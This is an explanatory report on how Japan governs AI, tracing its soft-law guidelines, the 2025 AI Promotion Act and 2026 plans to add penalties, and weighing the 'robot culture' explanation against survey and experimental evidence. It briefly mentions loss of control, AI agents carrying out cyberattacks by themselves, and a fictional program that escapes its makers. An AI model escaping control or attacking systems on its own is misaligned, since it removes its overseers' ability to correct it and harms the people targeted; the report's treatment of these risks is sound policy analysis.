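# Robot culture, industrial policy and Japan's approach to governing AI

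## What Japan's position is, and what there is to explain

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidelines that carry no legal penalties. Its government wants AI to spread as widely as possible, partly because the country is ageing and short of workers. Japan has also led the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in writing a voluntary code for the companies that build the most advanced systems. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the country's first AI statute, which contains no penalties. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add penalties.

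Many writers attribute this record to a culture comfortable with robots, and others to demography, industrial weakness, legal habit or foreign policy. These explanations are hard to compare because "Japan's approach" covers several policies that different bodies adopted at different times.

### Soft law and hard law

Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that carry official weight but no legal penalty. Hard law means statutes and regulations that a court or an agency can enforce.

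Japan's main example of soft law on AI is the *AI Business Operator Guidelines*, which two ministries issued together in April 2024. They set out ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper by the government's AI strategy team (AI戦略チーム) on how Japan might regulate AI, calls this method "goal-based", meaning that the state sets the goals and firms choose how to reach them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the ministries have promised to keep revising them.

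The Road Transport Vehicle Act is an example of hard law that applies to AI, although it predates modern AI and covers cars of every kind. Before anyone may put a self-driving car on a Japanese road, the state must examine its automated driving equipment against safety standards, under the conditions it was designed for, and approve it.

The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) is the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. In it, Habuka, a lawyer and research professor at Kyoto University, said that most Japanese guidance is only reference material, but that a company that follows it may lower its risk of losing a civil suit. He worked on digital governance at the economy ministry, wrote several of the white papers behind the current policy, and now heads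 an association of nearly 100 companies concerned with AI governance. He is therefore a good source on what officials intended, but less detached about how well the policy worked.

Governments can also combine the two kinds of law. Under co-regulation, as the AI strategy team described it, a statute sets the basic duties, and public and private experts together write the details as guidelines or standards. In May 2024 the team surveyed other countries and found that the European Union was building a broad body of hard law, with technical standards to fill in the details. The United States relied mostly on voluntary commitments but required developers of the largest models to submit reports. Japan had no hard law aimed specifically at large or high-risk AI.

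### Who makes AI policy

Two ministries did most of the early work. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), called the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) until 2001, oversees industry and mainly wants businesses to use AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) handles telecommunications and, according to Habuka, focuses more on ethical and social issues. MIC also represents Japan on AI at the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and it led the negotiations on the G7 code. The two ministries share responsibility for the business guidelines.

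Regulators also deal with AI in their own fields: the Financial Services Agency in banking, the Personal Information Protection Commission in privacy, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs in copyright. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government set up in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, studies how to test AI models and publishes guidance on testing, but it has no power to impose penalties.

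The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, coordinates AI policy, though according to Habuka it lacked a clear mandate to do so until the 2025 statute created the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs the headquarters and every cabinet minister is a member, according to *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of slides the Cabinet Office prepared for its expert panel on AI strategy. The headquarters prepares the AI Basic Plan, the cabinet document that sets national priorities.

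Its meetings can change policy quickly. On 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Takaichi told the minister in charge to have a fuller one ready by the following summer. According to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper on the revision, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), she wanted it to include investment targets, institutional reforms and a data strategy.

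### Four features of the position

Japan's domestic AI rules are light. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 has 28 articles. Only one of them in substance concerns companies, and none sets a penalty, according to *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. By contrast, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and US states such as California can impose fines of up to $1 million. Japanese officials presented these figures to a government working group in November 2026, according to the news site 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

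Japan regulates AI lightly, but existing laws apply to its use. Terakawa and Sanz point out in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, an overview for privacy and AI professionals, that anyone who breaks the privacy or copyright statutes with AI still faces penalties under them. In 2025, newspaper companies including the Yomiuri Shimbun sued over AI services' use of their articles. But Japan had no penalties specific to AI. According to Habuka, the official reasoning was that AI works by statistics on large data sets, so it mostly amplifies risks that existing laws already cover, and that each sector's regulator is best placed to deal with them.

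Japan nearly moved away from relying on existing laws and voluntary effort once before. In early 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a concept paper recommending rules for the most powerful models, and the strategy team's paper of May 2024 raised the same possibility. The government then convened an expert group, which heard from 15 researchers, companies and others over seven meetings, according to a summary by the group and its parent council (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会). Their final text, *中間とりまとめ* ("Interim Report"), published in February 2025, returned to the earlier approach.

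Habuka treats 2024 as an exception, when Japan was following Brussels and Washington. He gives several reasons for the return to its earlier approach: experts still could not assess the risks of advanced models well, President Trump had repealed the American order on AI, Europe was worrying about overregulation, and the October 2024 election had left the Diet fragmented. He does not mention robots, but his account shows that officials had a stricter option and decided against it.

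The first aim of Japan's AI policy is promotion. The cabinet says it wants to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", a phrase from the heading of the opening chapter of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The AI Promotion Act itself encourages companies to use AI to become more efficient, which is unusual for a statute. According to the Cabinet Office's web page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the government passed it because Japan is behind in developing and using AI and many of its people are anxious about the risks.

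The economic case for AI rests on a long stagnation. The Cabinet Office's slide deck *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) reports that over the past 30 years the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth, or 15 million people. Business investment stayed flat at 80 to 90 trillion yen a year, and real wages per person rose by about 3 per cent, against roughly 50 per cent in the United States. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presents AI as a remedy for these problems, and admits that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. National security has since gained weight alongside these social aims. According to the OECD's policy database, the science and technology plan that the cabinet adopted in March 2026 ties research policy more closely to economic security, whereas its predecessor stressed a social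 vision.

Japan has taken a leading role in developing voluntary international codes for AI. It proposed principles for AI development to the other G7 governments in April 2016, at a meeting of communications ministers in Takamatsu. In 2023, as G7 president, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process. Taking the lead in international cooperation is also one of the basic principles of Japan's AI Promotion Act.

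Japan's view of AI safety has centred on misuse and trust. Researchers on AI safety often worry about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, but this worry had a small place in Japanese policy until 2026. The strategy team's paper of May 2024 grouped the risks that might need special measures under headings such as product safety, human rights, crime and security, and intellectual property. It gave loss of control one sentence under "other risks", after job losses, and attributed the warning to some academics. The slogan of the first AI Basic Plan was "Trustworthy AI". In the second plan, of July 2026, the cabinet's survey of recent risks included copyright, the use of people's voices without permission, emotional dependence on AI, and cyberattacks that AI agents carry out by themselves.

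Cyberattacks had become the pressing issue by then. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the cabinet revised the plan only half a year after adopting the first, amid rapid changes that included the launch of Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. In a November 2026 draft, the working group reviewing the AI law went further and included AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious social disruption among the risks the new rules should cover. The draft also confirmed promotion as the state's basic policy. Of the four features, light rules and the view of safety were therefore changing at the end of 2026, while the cabinet held to promotion.

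### Chronology, 2016 to November 2026

The last line of the table is based on Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a news agency report on the outline of the bill.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | The government introduces Society 5.0, its vision of a society that joins digital and physical systems to serve growth and social needs | Terakawa and Sanz |
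| April 2016 | Japan proposes principles for AI development to G7 ministers in Takamatsu | AI strategy team |
| March 2019 | The government adopts principles for a human-centred AI society | Cabinet Office |
| 2021 | METI recommends non-binding guidance as the main tool for governing AI | CSIS |
| May 2023 | Prime Minister Kishida proposes the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit | AI strategy team |
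| December 2023 | The G7 approves the principles and the code of conduct | AI strategy team |
| February 2024 | Japan AISI opens | AI strategy team |
| April 2024 | METI and MIC issue the business guidelines | AI strategy team |
| May 2024 | A government paper raises legal duties for developers of large models | AI strategy team |
| February 2025 | The expert group's interim report returns to existing laws and voluntary effort | AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 |
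| May 2025 | The Diet passes the AI Promotion Act, without penalties | Cabinet Office |
| September 2025 | The Act comes fully into force, with the AI Strategic Headquarters | Cabinet Office |
| December 2025 | The cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan | Cabinet Office |
| July 2026 | The cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan | Cabinet Office |
| November 2026 | A government panel outlines a bill to add penalties to the AI law | Jiji Press |

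### The candidate explanations

An explanation of Japan's position has to account for the four features and for the timing of the move toward regulation in 2024, the retreat in 2025 and the penalties proposal in 2026. Writers on Japan have put forward five explanations.

The robot-culture explanation holds that popular stories about friendly robots, and perhaps older beliefs that spirits live in animals, trees and stones, have left the Japanese with little fear of intelligent machines. The legal-culture explanation is that Japanese firms follow official advice without the threat of punishment, so the state does not need penalties. Some writers start from the labour shortage and argue that an ageing country needs machines to do work it no longer has people for, so its government will be slow to restrict them. Others stress industrial weakness and argue that a country behind in building and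 using AI cannot risk rules that might slow it further. The diplomatic explanation is that voluntary codes suit a government that wants to lead international rule-making and keep its own rules compatible with both American and European ones.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. When asked how Japan's policy began, Habuka named both the ageing population and the robot-friendly culture.

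## Robot culture: the postwar stories and the claims made about them

Writers who explain Japan's AI policy by its "robot culture" use the phrase for three different things. It can mean the popular robot stories, mostly comics and animation, that Japanese children have grown up with since the 1950s. It can mean a belief that objects can have a spirit, which these writers usually trace to Buddhism or Shinto. Or it can mean the image of Japan as a country at ease with robots, which ministries, companies and journalists have all promoted.

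A person can love a robot in a comic without thinking that machines have souls, and a ministry can advertise the Japanese as friends of robots whether or not they are, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### The stories

Writers on this subject cite *Astro Boy* more than any other story. The cartoonist Osamu Tezuka began it in 1952 and brought it to television in 1963. In the story, a scientist loses his son in a traffic accident and builds a robot in the boy's likeness. When he sees that the robot will never grow up, he sells it to a circus. A kinder scientist rescues the robot, who goes to school, lives with a robot family and protects people from criminals and hostile machines.

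Astro Boy is a friend to humans, but they often don't return his friendship. Robots in his world live under laws that humans wrote for them, and people insult, exploit and scrap them. In *The Blue Knight*, a story from the mid-1960s, a robot leads a revolt to found a state for robots, and Astro Boy takes the robots' side. Late in his life, Tezuka complained that people read the series as a promise that technology would bring happiness.

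In *Tetsujin 28*, which Mitsuteru Yokoyama began in 1956, the Japanese military develops a giant robot as a weapon near the end of the Second World War. After the war, the inventor's son, a boy detective, controls it. The robot has no mind and obeys whoever holds the remote control, so the danger in the story comes from people, including the gangsters and spies who keep trying to steal it.

*Doraemon*, which started at the end of 1969, comes closest to the robot companion that foreign writers describe. Nobita is a lazy and unlucky schoolboy whose descendant sends a robot cat, Doraemon, back from the twenty-second century to look after him. Doraemon sleeps in the bedroom cupboard, eats with the family and lends Nobita gadgets from the future. Nobita usually gets into trouble by misusing them.

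*Mobile Suit Gundam* (1979) is a war story. Fighting between Earth and a group of space colonies has killed half of humanity in about a month, and a teenager climbs into a prototype fighting machine when the enemy attacks his home. The giant robots are piloted vehicles, not companions, and the series focuses on what the war does to the pilots.

*Ghost in the Shell*, a comic from 1989 and an animated film from 1995, is the story closest to present worries about AI. Its heroine is a police officer whose body is almost entirely artificial, in a world where hackers can rewrite a person's memories. She hunts a hacker who turns out to be a program that a government agency wrote for espionage. The program became aware of itself, escaped and asked for asylum. At the end of the film she merges with it. The story is about loss of control, but its heroine is more curious than afraid.

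These five stories give little support to the idea that Japanese robot fiction is free of fear. Two centre on weapons, one on a persecuted minority and one on a program that escapes its makers. Only *Doraemon* fully fits the picture of the friendly robot. But Japanese readers did get many stories with robots as heroes and as members of a household, and got them unusually early.

Whether that differs much from the West depends on which stories one picks. Comparing *Astro Boy* with *The Terminator* shows a large difference, but comparing *Tetsujin 28* with *WALL-E* reverses the contrast. A fair test would need a sample not chosen to make the point. Sakura (2021) tried something similar with pictures in *Robot and ukiyo-e*. He searched Google in English and Japanese for words such as "robot", "human" and "relationships", and took the first 100 images of people or robots from each search.

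In the first English set, 39 images showed a person and a robot facing each other, and 12 showed them looking in the same direction. In the Japanese set, 12 showed them facing each other and 21 showed them looking in the same direction. Half of the Japanese images showed a robot with no person, compared with 15 of the English images. A second set of search words gave a similar contrast between facing each other and looking in the same direction.

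Sakura connects this with a psychiatrist's finding that mother and child look together at something else in about 20 per cent of Japanese woodblock prints of the pair, against about 5 per cent of Western paintings. He suggests that Japanese image-makers unconsciously treat the robot as a companion who can share attention. The contrast is real, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because search results depend on which websites and picture agencies serve each language, and a stock photograph is little guide to how its viewers feel. Sakura also allows that the causation might run the other way, with Western hostility to robots producing the face-to-face pictures.

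### The argument from Shinto and Buddhism

The claim about belief is more ambitious, since it is meant to explain why the friendly stories took hold. Joi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur who then directed the MIT Media Lab, gave it its best-known form in the magazine *Wired*. Ito (2018), in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, put the difference down to religion and to the West's history of slavery on an industrial scale. His argument and others like it come to this:

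1. Shinto and Buddhism hold that spirit, or the capacity for enlightenment, is present in everything, including things that people make.
2. Japanese people have absorbed this outlook, whether or not they call themselves religious.
3. People with this outlook accept a humanlike machine as a fellow being, and so do not fear it.
4. Judaism and Christianity set humans above the rest of creation, so people in the West see a humanlike machine as an intruder or a slave who may rebel.

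The conclusion is that the Japanese accept robots more readily than Westerners do.

The Buddhist version is older than Ito's essay. Masahiro Mori, a robotics engineer, wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1981) that "robots have the Buddha-nature in them". Šabanović (2014) quotes this line in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*. Buddha-nature is the capacity for enlightenment that many East Asian Buddhists find in all things. Mori was partly making a point about people, who he thought gain dignity by recognising the nature they share with a machine rather than by mastering it.

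In *'Rinri'*, Kitano (2006) traced Japanese approval of robots to Shinto animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural and man-made things, and to *rinri* (ethics). Kojiro Honda of Kanazawa Medical University gave a fuller account of Shinto theology in a 2023 workshop talk, which appears in the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation*. In the Shinto he described, the first deity produced two forces, one expanding and one contracting, which gave rise to four kinds of soul (courage, intelligence, fraternity and love) present in rocks and rivers as well as in people. He sees this outlook in ordinary customs, such as holding funerals for old dolls, and in a Kanazawa shrine's monuments to worn-out knives and to the fish used in sushi.

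Ito's essay recalls a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor showed a picture of a factory robot with a cap and a name. The robot's human colleagues treated it as one of them. The essay also quotes Tezuka as saying that in Japan robots met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". Tezuka's own comics are a good reason to doubt him, because they include characters who hate robots and robots that rebel.

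### Objections to the argument

Most Japanese people hold no such doctrine. Honda himself said that many of them say they have no religion. He argued that Shinto works as a hidden framework, which shows in habits such as giving thanks before a meal or visiting a shrine at New Year. That may be right, but the claim is hard to test if habits count as evidence of a belief that people deny holding.

People's habits also differ from their beliefs in the case that looks most favourable to the argument about robot animism. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021) describe a memorial service that a priest held for 109 robot dogs at a rural Buddhist temple in early 2018. The priest reflected on what robot companions can teach people about Buddha-nature, and a small humanoid robot ended the service by reciting a sutra. White and Katsuno found owners who were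 amused as well as moved. These owners knew the dogs were artificial and still enjoyed treating them as alive.

Blessings are not special to robots either. Shinto priests bless new cars and building sites, and the Japanese state still inspects the cars.

People who see spirits in things may still fear them, because a spirit can bear a grudge. In a well-known Japanese tale from the late Middle Ages, discarded household tools turn into demons and take revenge on humans. Shinto can also be used to explain opposite attitudes to technology equally well, so it does not predict much. Honda used it to explain both why the Japanese welcome robots and why they are cooler towards transhumanism, the use of machines and AI to enhance the human body and mind.

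Mori is difficult to cite as evidence here, because he also wrote the most famous account of why robots disturb people. In a 1970 essay, he proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, but that their liking drops sharply when it is almost but not quite human. He called this drop the "uncanny valley". According to White, who interviewed her, the American anthropologist Jennifer Robertson reads Mori as saying that the eerie feeling can fade quickly as people adapt. Even so, his theory begins with Japanese unease about robots.

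The contrast with the West is weak too, and Ito's own essay contains the best counterexample. An American military officer stopped a test in which a many-legged robot cleared mines by stepping on them, because he thought the test was inhumane. The researcher Cosima Wagner, whom Šabanović cites, argues that people worldwide treat advanced technology as if it were alive. Ito also wrongly called Shinto Japan's official national religion. The 1947 constitution separates religion from the state.

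His professor also used the Luddites as an example, claiming that these English textile workers smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century because the West dislikes the idea of things with spirits. The more obvious reason is that the machines threatened their wages. Economic reasons may also explain the robot with the cap. Miyanaga, writing when Japan had about 70 per cent of the world's robots, noted that sociologists mostly attributed this share to working conditions. Large Japanese companies hired their core workers straight from school or university and moved them to other jobs when robots took over their tasks. These workers could give a robot a name without fearing that it would take their jobs.

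Differences in religion do not match differences in robot use across countries. In a 2020 ranking that Sakura cites, Singapore had the most industrial robots per worker, followed by South Korea and then Japan, with Germany close behind. Shinto has almost no following in Singapore or South Korea, and more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian. Sakura wonders whether something common to East Asia matters, and one Japanese roboticist told Šabanović that Koreans and Chinese, like the Japanese, find it easy to imagine a mind in a stone. Such a shared outlook would support a version of the claim about East Asia, but not one about Japan alone.

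Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms in car and electronics factories, so the figures reflect what a country manufactures and are weak evidence of whether people would want a robot at home. Surveys of attitudes are more direct evidence. In Sakura's reading, the studies available in 2021 had not confirmed any special Japanese attachment to robots, and a few had found slightly more dislike of them in Japan than in Western countries.

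Others doubt that this attitude, called "techno-animism", exists in the form its supporters describe. The term, which Honda credits to the anthropologist Takuji Okuno, means recognising a soul in technical objects and seeking a friendly relation with them. Kureha (2021) criticises the idea in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"). He agrees that a country's culture should affect how it brings robots into daily life, so he wants that culture to be described correctly.

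Even if Japanese people are fond of robots, they will not necessarily be fond of software such as chatbots, which have no body or face, still less prefer to regulate it lightly. Daniel White said at the German Institute's workshop that robots and AI have quite separate histories in Japan, and the vocabulary reflects this. An early word for robot, *jinzō ningen*, suggests a person made by craft, whereas the word for AI, *jinkō chinō*, uses a different term for "artificial" that people associate with modern Western technology. White thinks companies are now joining the two by building robots that respond to emotion.

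### Who built the national image

Roboticists, officials and journalists often trace today's robots back through Astro Boy to old mechanical dolls. Šabanović studied how people put this story together. She spent four months of 2005 at a government robotics laboratory in Tsukuba, interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories, and continued studying the field for years afterwards. She argues that Japan's robot culture contains several "invented traditions", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for recent practices presented as ancient.

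*Karakuri* were clockwork dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867), some of which could carry tea to a guest. They had become relatively obscure by the twentieth century. Writers revived interest in them in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japan only copied technology from abroad. The image of robots as friendly is also more recent than it seems. The historian Kenji Ito, on whom Šabanović relies, found that popular pictures in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from foreign countries.

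Both threatening and friendly robots appeared in Japan before the war, and later writers kept the friendly kind. In 1924 a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots gain emotions and revolt against humanity. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura exhibited Gakutensoku, a robot more than three metres tall that could smile and, according to White, suggested harmony between machines and nature. White sees it as the start of a Japanese tradition of showing robots to the public as something other than a threat.

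After the economic bubble burst in the early 1990s, Japan's economy ministry shifted its focus from industrial robots towards robots for homes and care, hoping to create new markets and prepare for an ageing society. Celia Spoden, who chaired the session at the German Institute's workshop, said that government, industry, universities and the media had drawn on Shinto, animism, pride in craftsmanship and theories of Japanese uniqueness to build a "Japanese robot tradition".

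Over 22 million people visited the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where about a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The organisers placed karakuri dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion. The robots fitted METI's plan to make "partner robots" a growth industry. A trade association and a government agency wrote special safety guidelines for the event because they feared that an accident might hold back the spread of robots, which suggests that they did not take public acceptance for granted.

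Roboticists did similar work on a smaller scale, often for practical reasons. Takanori Shibata designed PARO, a robot seal for the elderly that had reached thirty countries by the time Šabanović wrote. He described it to her as a continuation of the crafts of his home town, Nanto, and each seal comes with a birth certificate listing Nanto as its birthplace. Workers do trim the fur by hand, but PARO also contains parts from companies around the world, and Shibata developed it partly while visiting MIT and Zurich.

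The makers of HRP-2, a humanoid robot meant for construction sites and homes, taught it a folk dance. They wanted to preserve dances that might die out. They had also spent six years with industrial partners looking for a commercial use without finding one, and a group of rural hotels had offered to buy the robot as a dancer. The dance was too fast for the hardware, and one researcher said that it "destroys the robot".

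The same team considered modelling HRP-2 on Astro Boy but decided against it, mainly because a slim, round body leaves no room for the parts. Astro Boy is also a child, and the researchers feared complaints about making a child work. They hired an artist from *Patlabor*, an animated series about robots that do municipal and industrial jobs. In this case the stories did affect a real machine, though the researchers saw the most famous one as a problem.

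Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo presented animism as a scientific starting point. Their popular books describe robots as a "third existence" between the living and the non-living. Atsuo Takanishi, one of the university's leading roboticists, told a workshop in 2007 that the Japanese treat everything as having a soul, and linked this to a contested theory that they process natural sounds in the left half of the brain. He has also written that Japan's success with robots comes from a combination of a peaceful national history, karakuri, comics, religion and "the Japanese use of the brain".

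Some of the supposedly native ideas came from abroad. *Kansei*, roughly "sensibility", is the key word of a Japanese school of engineering that designs products around users' feelings. *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) shows that the word began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*. Researchers and government agencies later presented it as uniquely Japanese. Several of Japan's best-known companion robots, including Pepper and Aibo, read or express emotion using a model by the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a few basic emotions look the same in every culture.

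Robertson, who has studied the subject longest, is the most critical. Her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) examines the government's plans for households with robots, including a blueprint from Shinzo Abe's first term as prime minister. According to a review for the Japan Society, she finds similarities with wartime right-wing propaganda and concludes that the plans use advanced technology to defend a traditional, patriarchal family. Robots that care for the old and keep house would let the country avoid harder changes. A researcher who had helped with a METI plan made a similar point to Šabanović, telling her that foreign workers make people in Japan nervous and that this was one reason robots had succeeded there.

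The promotion of robots in Japan has continued. *Staging the Robot*, an article based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, found that displays of care robots in Japan present them as already reliable and safe, and often leave out the views of their intended users.

### Techno-orientalism

Foreigners helped to build the image of Japan as a nation that loves robots, and profited from it. The American writer Frederik Schodt called Japan the "Robot Kingdom" in a 1988 book, and similar books followed, such as *Loving the Machine*. Spoden describes an exchange in which Western media make Japan's love of robots look exotic and Japanese media present their own country the same way.

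In 1995 the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins named this habit techno-orientalism. Orientalism is the older Western practice of imagining Asia as timeless, spiritual and backward. Techno-orientalism still treats the East as foreign, but imagines it as hypermodern and strange, a place where the future has already arrived and people are a little like machines. A factory robot with a Shinto blessing suits this picture because it combines the ancient and the futuristic.

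Kerry McInerney, who studies the politics of AI, argues that the stereotype follows economic rivalry. In the 1980s Americans feared that Japan would buy up their country, novelists and film-makers imagined a future under Japanese companies, and Republican members of Congress smashed Japanese products on Capitol Hill. In Detroit two white car workers who blamed the Japanese for lost jobs killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American. McInerney finds much the same language in American talk of an AI race with China. If she is right, the stereotype moved from Japan to China when the rival changed, so it probably did not rest on anything specific to Japanese religion.

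This explains why the story of the robot-loving Japanese is so popular abroad, but it does not show that the story is false. A flattering or insulting stereotype can be partly accurate, and only evidence about what people in Japan think can show whether this one is.

### What survives

The invented-tradition critique also has weaknesses. Šabanović interviewed in English, and her subjects knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, so they may have talked up their culture for a foreign visitor. She acknowledges this, but replies that they raised the subject unprompted and also wrote about it in their publications. More fundamentally, a recent tradition can still be real. A roboticist born in 1960 grew up with Astro Boy, whatever people thought about robots in 1930, and one member of the HRP-2 team kept blueprints of the character on his office wall.

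Some people also take up the image without any ministry's help. Gray (2026) describes a grassroots "Robot Friendly" initiative through which owners bring household robots into public places as members of the family. These owners, like those at the temple, are a small, self-selected group, but the government did not create their affection for robots.

Since the 1950s Japan has had a large stock of popular stories in which robots can be heroes and companions as well as weapons. Engineers drew on these stories, and officials used them to give a friendly image to policies they already wanted. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that this view of robots is ancient, that it follows from Shinto or Buddhism, or that nothing like it exists elsewhere.

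The critique also makes it harder to explain policy by robot culture. If ministries promoted the friendly image to win support for robots, the image is partly a product of the policy, and the ministries had decided to back robots before the public's supposed love of them could have influenced that decision.

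## Do people in Japan feel differently about robots and AI?

The image of the robot-loving Japanese could be accurate no matter who created it. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested it by giving people in Japan and elsewhere the same questionnaires, pictures, robots and games. They have found some real differences but no general fondness for robots among the Japanese, and in several studies Westerners were more positive. In opinion polls, people in Japan worry less about AI than Americans do, but they are not especially enthusiastic about it, and far fewer of them use it.

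### Questionnaires and reaction times

Several of the robot studies use the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which the Japanese researcher Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues developed in 2004. People rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with 14 statements about dealing with robots directly, robots' influence on society, and robots that have emotions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

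Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave a scale measuring attitudes towards robots to 24 Dutch people, 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands and 53 Japanese people, most of them students. They expected the Japanese to be especially positive, but the Japanese worried more than the other groups about robots' influence on society. The groups did not clearly differ on the rest of the scale. The researchers guessed that the Japanese see more robots and so know their limits better, but they had not asked participants about their experience with robots.

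A larger follow-up by Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, covered 467 people from seven countries. The team recruited about half of them through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots directly (averaging 1.49), followed by the British (1.67) and the Japanese (1.75). Germans (2.10) and Chinese (2.17) were clearly more negative than the Japanese. Mexicans scored 3.64, but there were only 21 of them. The Japanese had the highest average score on robots with emotions, though only their gap with the Germans was near the threshold of statistical significance.

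The researchers concluded that Japanese people are concerned about what robots will do to society. Their own averages hardly support this, because four of the other six nationalities worried more. Aibo fans were also more positive than other people, and they made up 60 per cent of the Japanese sample but only 38 per cent of the German one. On dealing with robots, the paper gives a Japanese average of 3.23 for Aibo fans and 2.07 for everyone else, which cannot combine to make its overall Japanese average of 1.75. Its numbers are a rough guide at best.

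Questionnaires on this subject are also weak because a Japanese person who has often heard that Japan loves robots may simply repeat it. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, tried to avoid this problem by adding an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort items into categories. Participants press one of two keys for each picture or word. If they are faster when humans share a key with pleasant words, and robots with unpleasant ones, than when the pairs are reversed, researchers infer that they associate humans more strongly with pleasantness.

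The participants were 237 academics at Osaka University and 479 at Indiana University. Because 95 per cent of the Japanese were men, compared with about half of the Americans, the fairest comparison is between the men. The Japanese men had much more experience with robots and felt slightly warmer towards them. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefers people) to +3 (strongly prefers robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. But the two groups had the same average on the implicit test of pleasantness, and both associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

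MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the small differences they found do not make Japan a robot-loving society. The paper reports an effect size of 0.79 for the gap in preference, which would be very large, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.18, so nationality accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. In earlier interviews, Japanese roboticists had often named Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none said they believed in it.

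### Pictures, meetings and games

People may react differently to a machine in front of them than to one described in a questionnaire. Haring, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2014), in *Perception of an Android Robot in Japan and Australia*, introduced 55 people at universities in Tokyo and 56 at a university in Sydney to Actroid-F, an android built to look like a Japanese woman. The robot asked each person to move a box, move it again, and touch its hand. Participants rated the robot before and after these tasks, then played a game in which they could give it some of their money, and it might return more or less than they gave.

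The Australian participants liked the robot more than the Japanese did from the start, and liked it even more after meeting it. They also entrusted it with more money and asked it more questions, including whether it could dream. The Japanese rated the robot as safer and moved their chairs closer to it with each task, from an average of 128 centimetres to 116, while the Australians stayed at about 122.

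Researchers have disagreed about which kind of robot Japanese people like. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, showed pictures of 18 faces to 58 Japanese and 54 Americans at universities near Kyoto and in Missouri, and told them that all the faces belonged to robots. The Japanese participants liked the toy-like and humanoid robots more than the Americans did, while the Americans gave higher ratings to the androids, the computer-generated faces and the photographs of real women.

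*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) found roughly the opposite in three online experiments with paid volunteers in the United States and Japan. In the first two, each person saw one picture, and the robots were described as companions and assistants for the home. The robots included Jibo and Kuri, which look like machines, and Nadine, an android modelled on the woman who designed it. The second experiment also used a photograph of the designer, labelled "robot" for some people and "human" for others. People then rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel, and the researchers reversed the scores to measure comfort from 0 to 10.

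| Picture | Americans, experiment 1 | Japanese, experiment 1 | Americans, experiment 2 | Japanese, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 | – | – |
| Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| Designer, labelled a robot | – | – | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Designer, labelled a human | – | – | 8.35 | 7.42 |

Humanlike robots made the Americans much less comfortable and the Japanese only somewhat less comfortable. In the first experiment, though, the Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with the two robots that look like machines, the kind most people meet.

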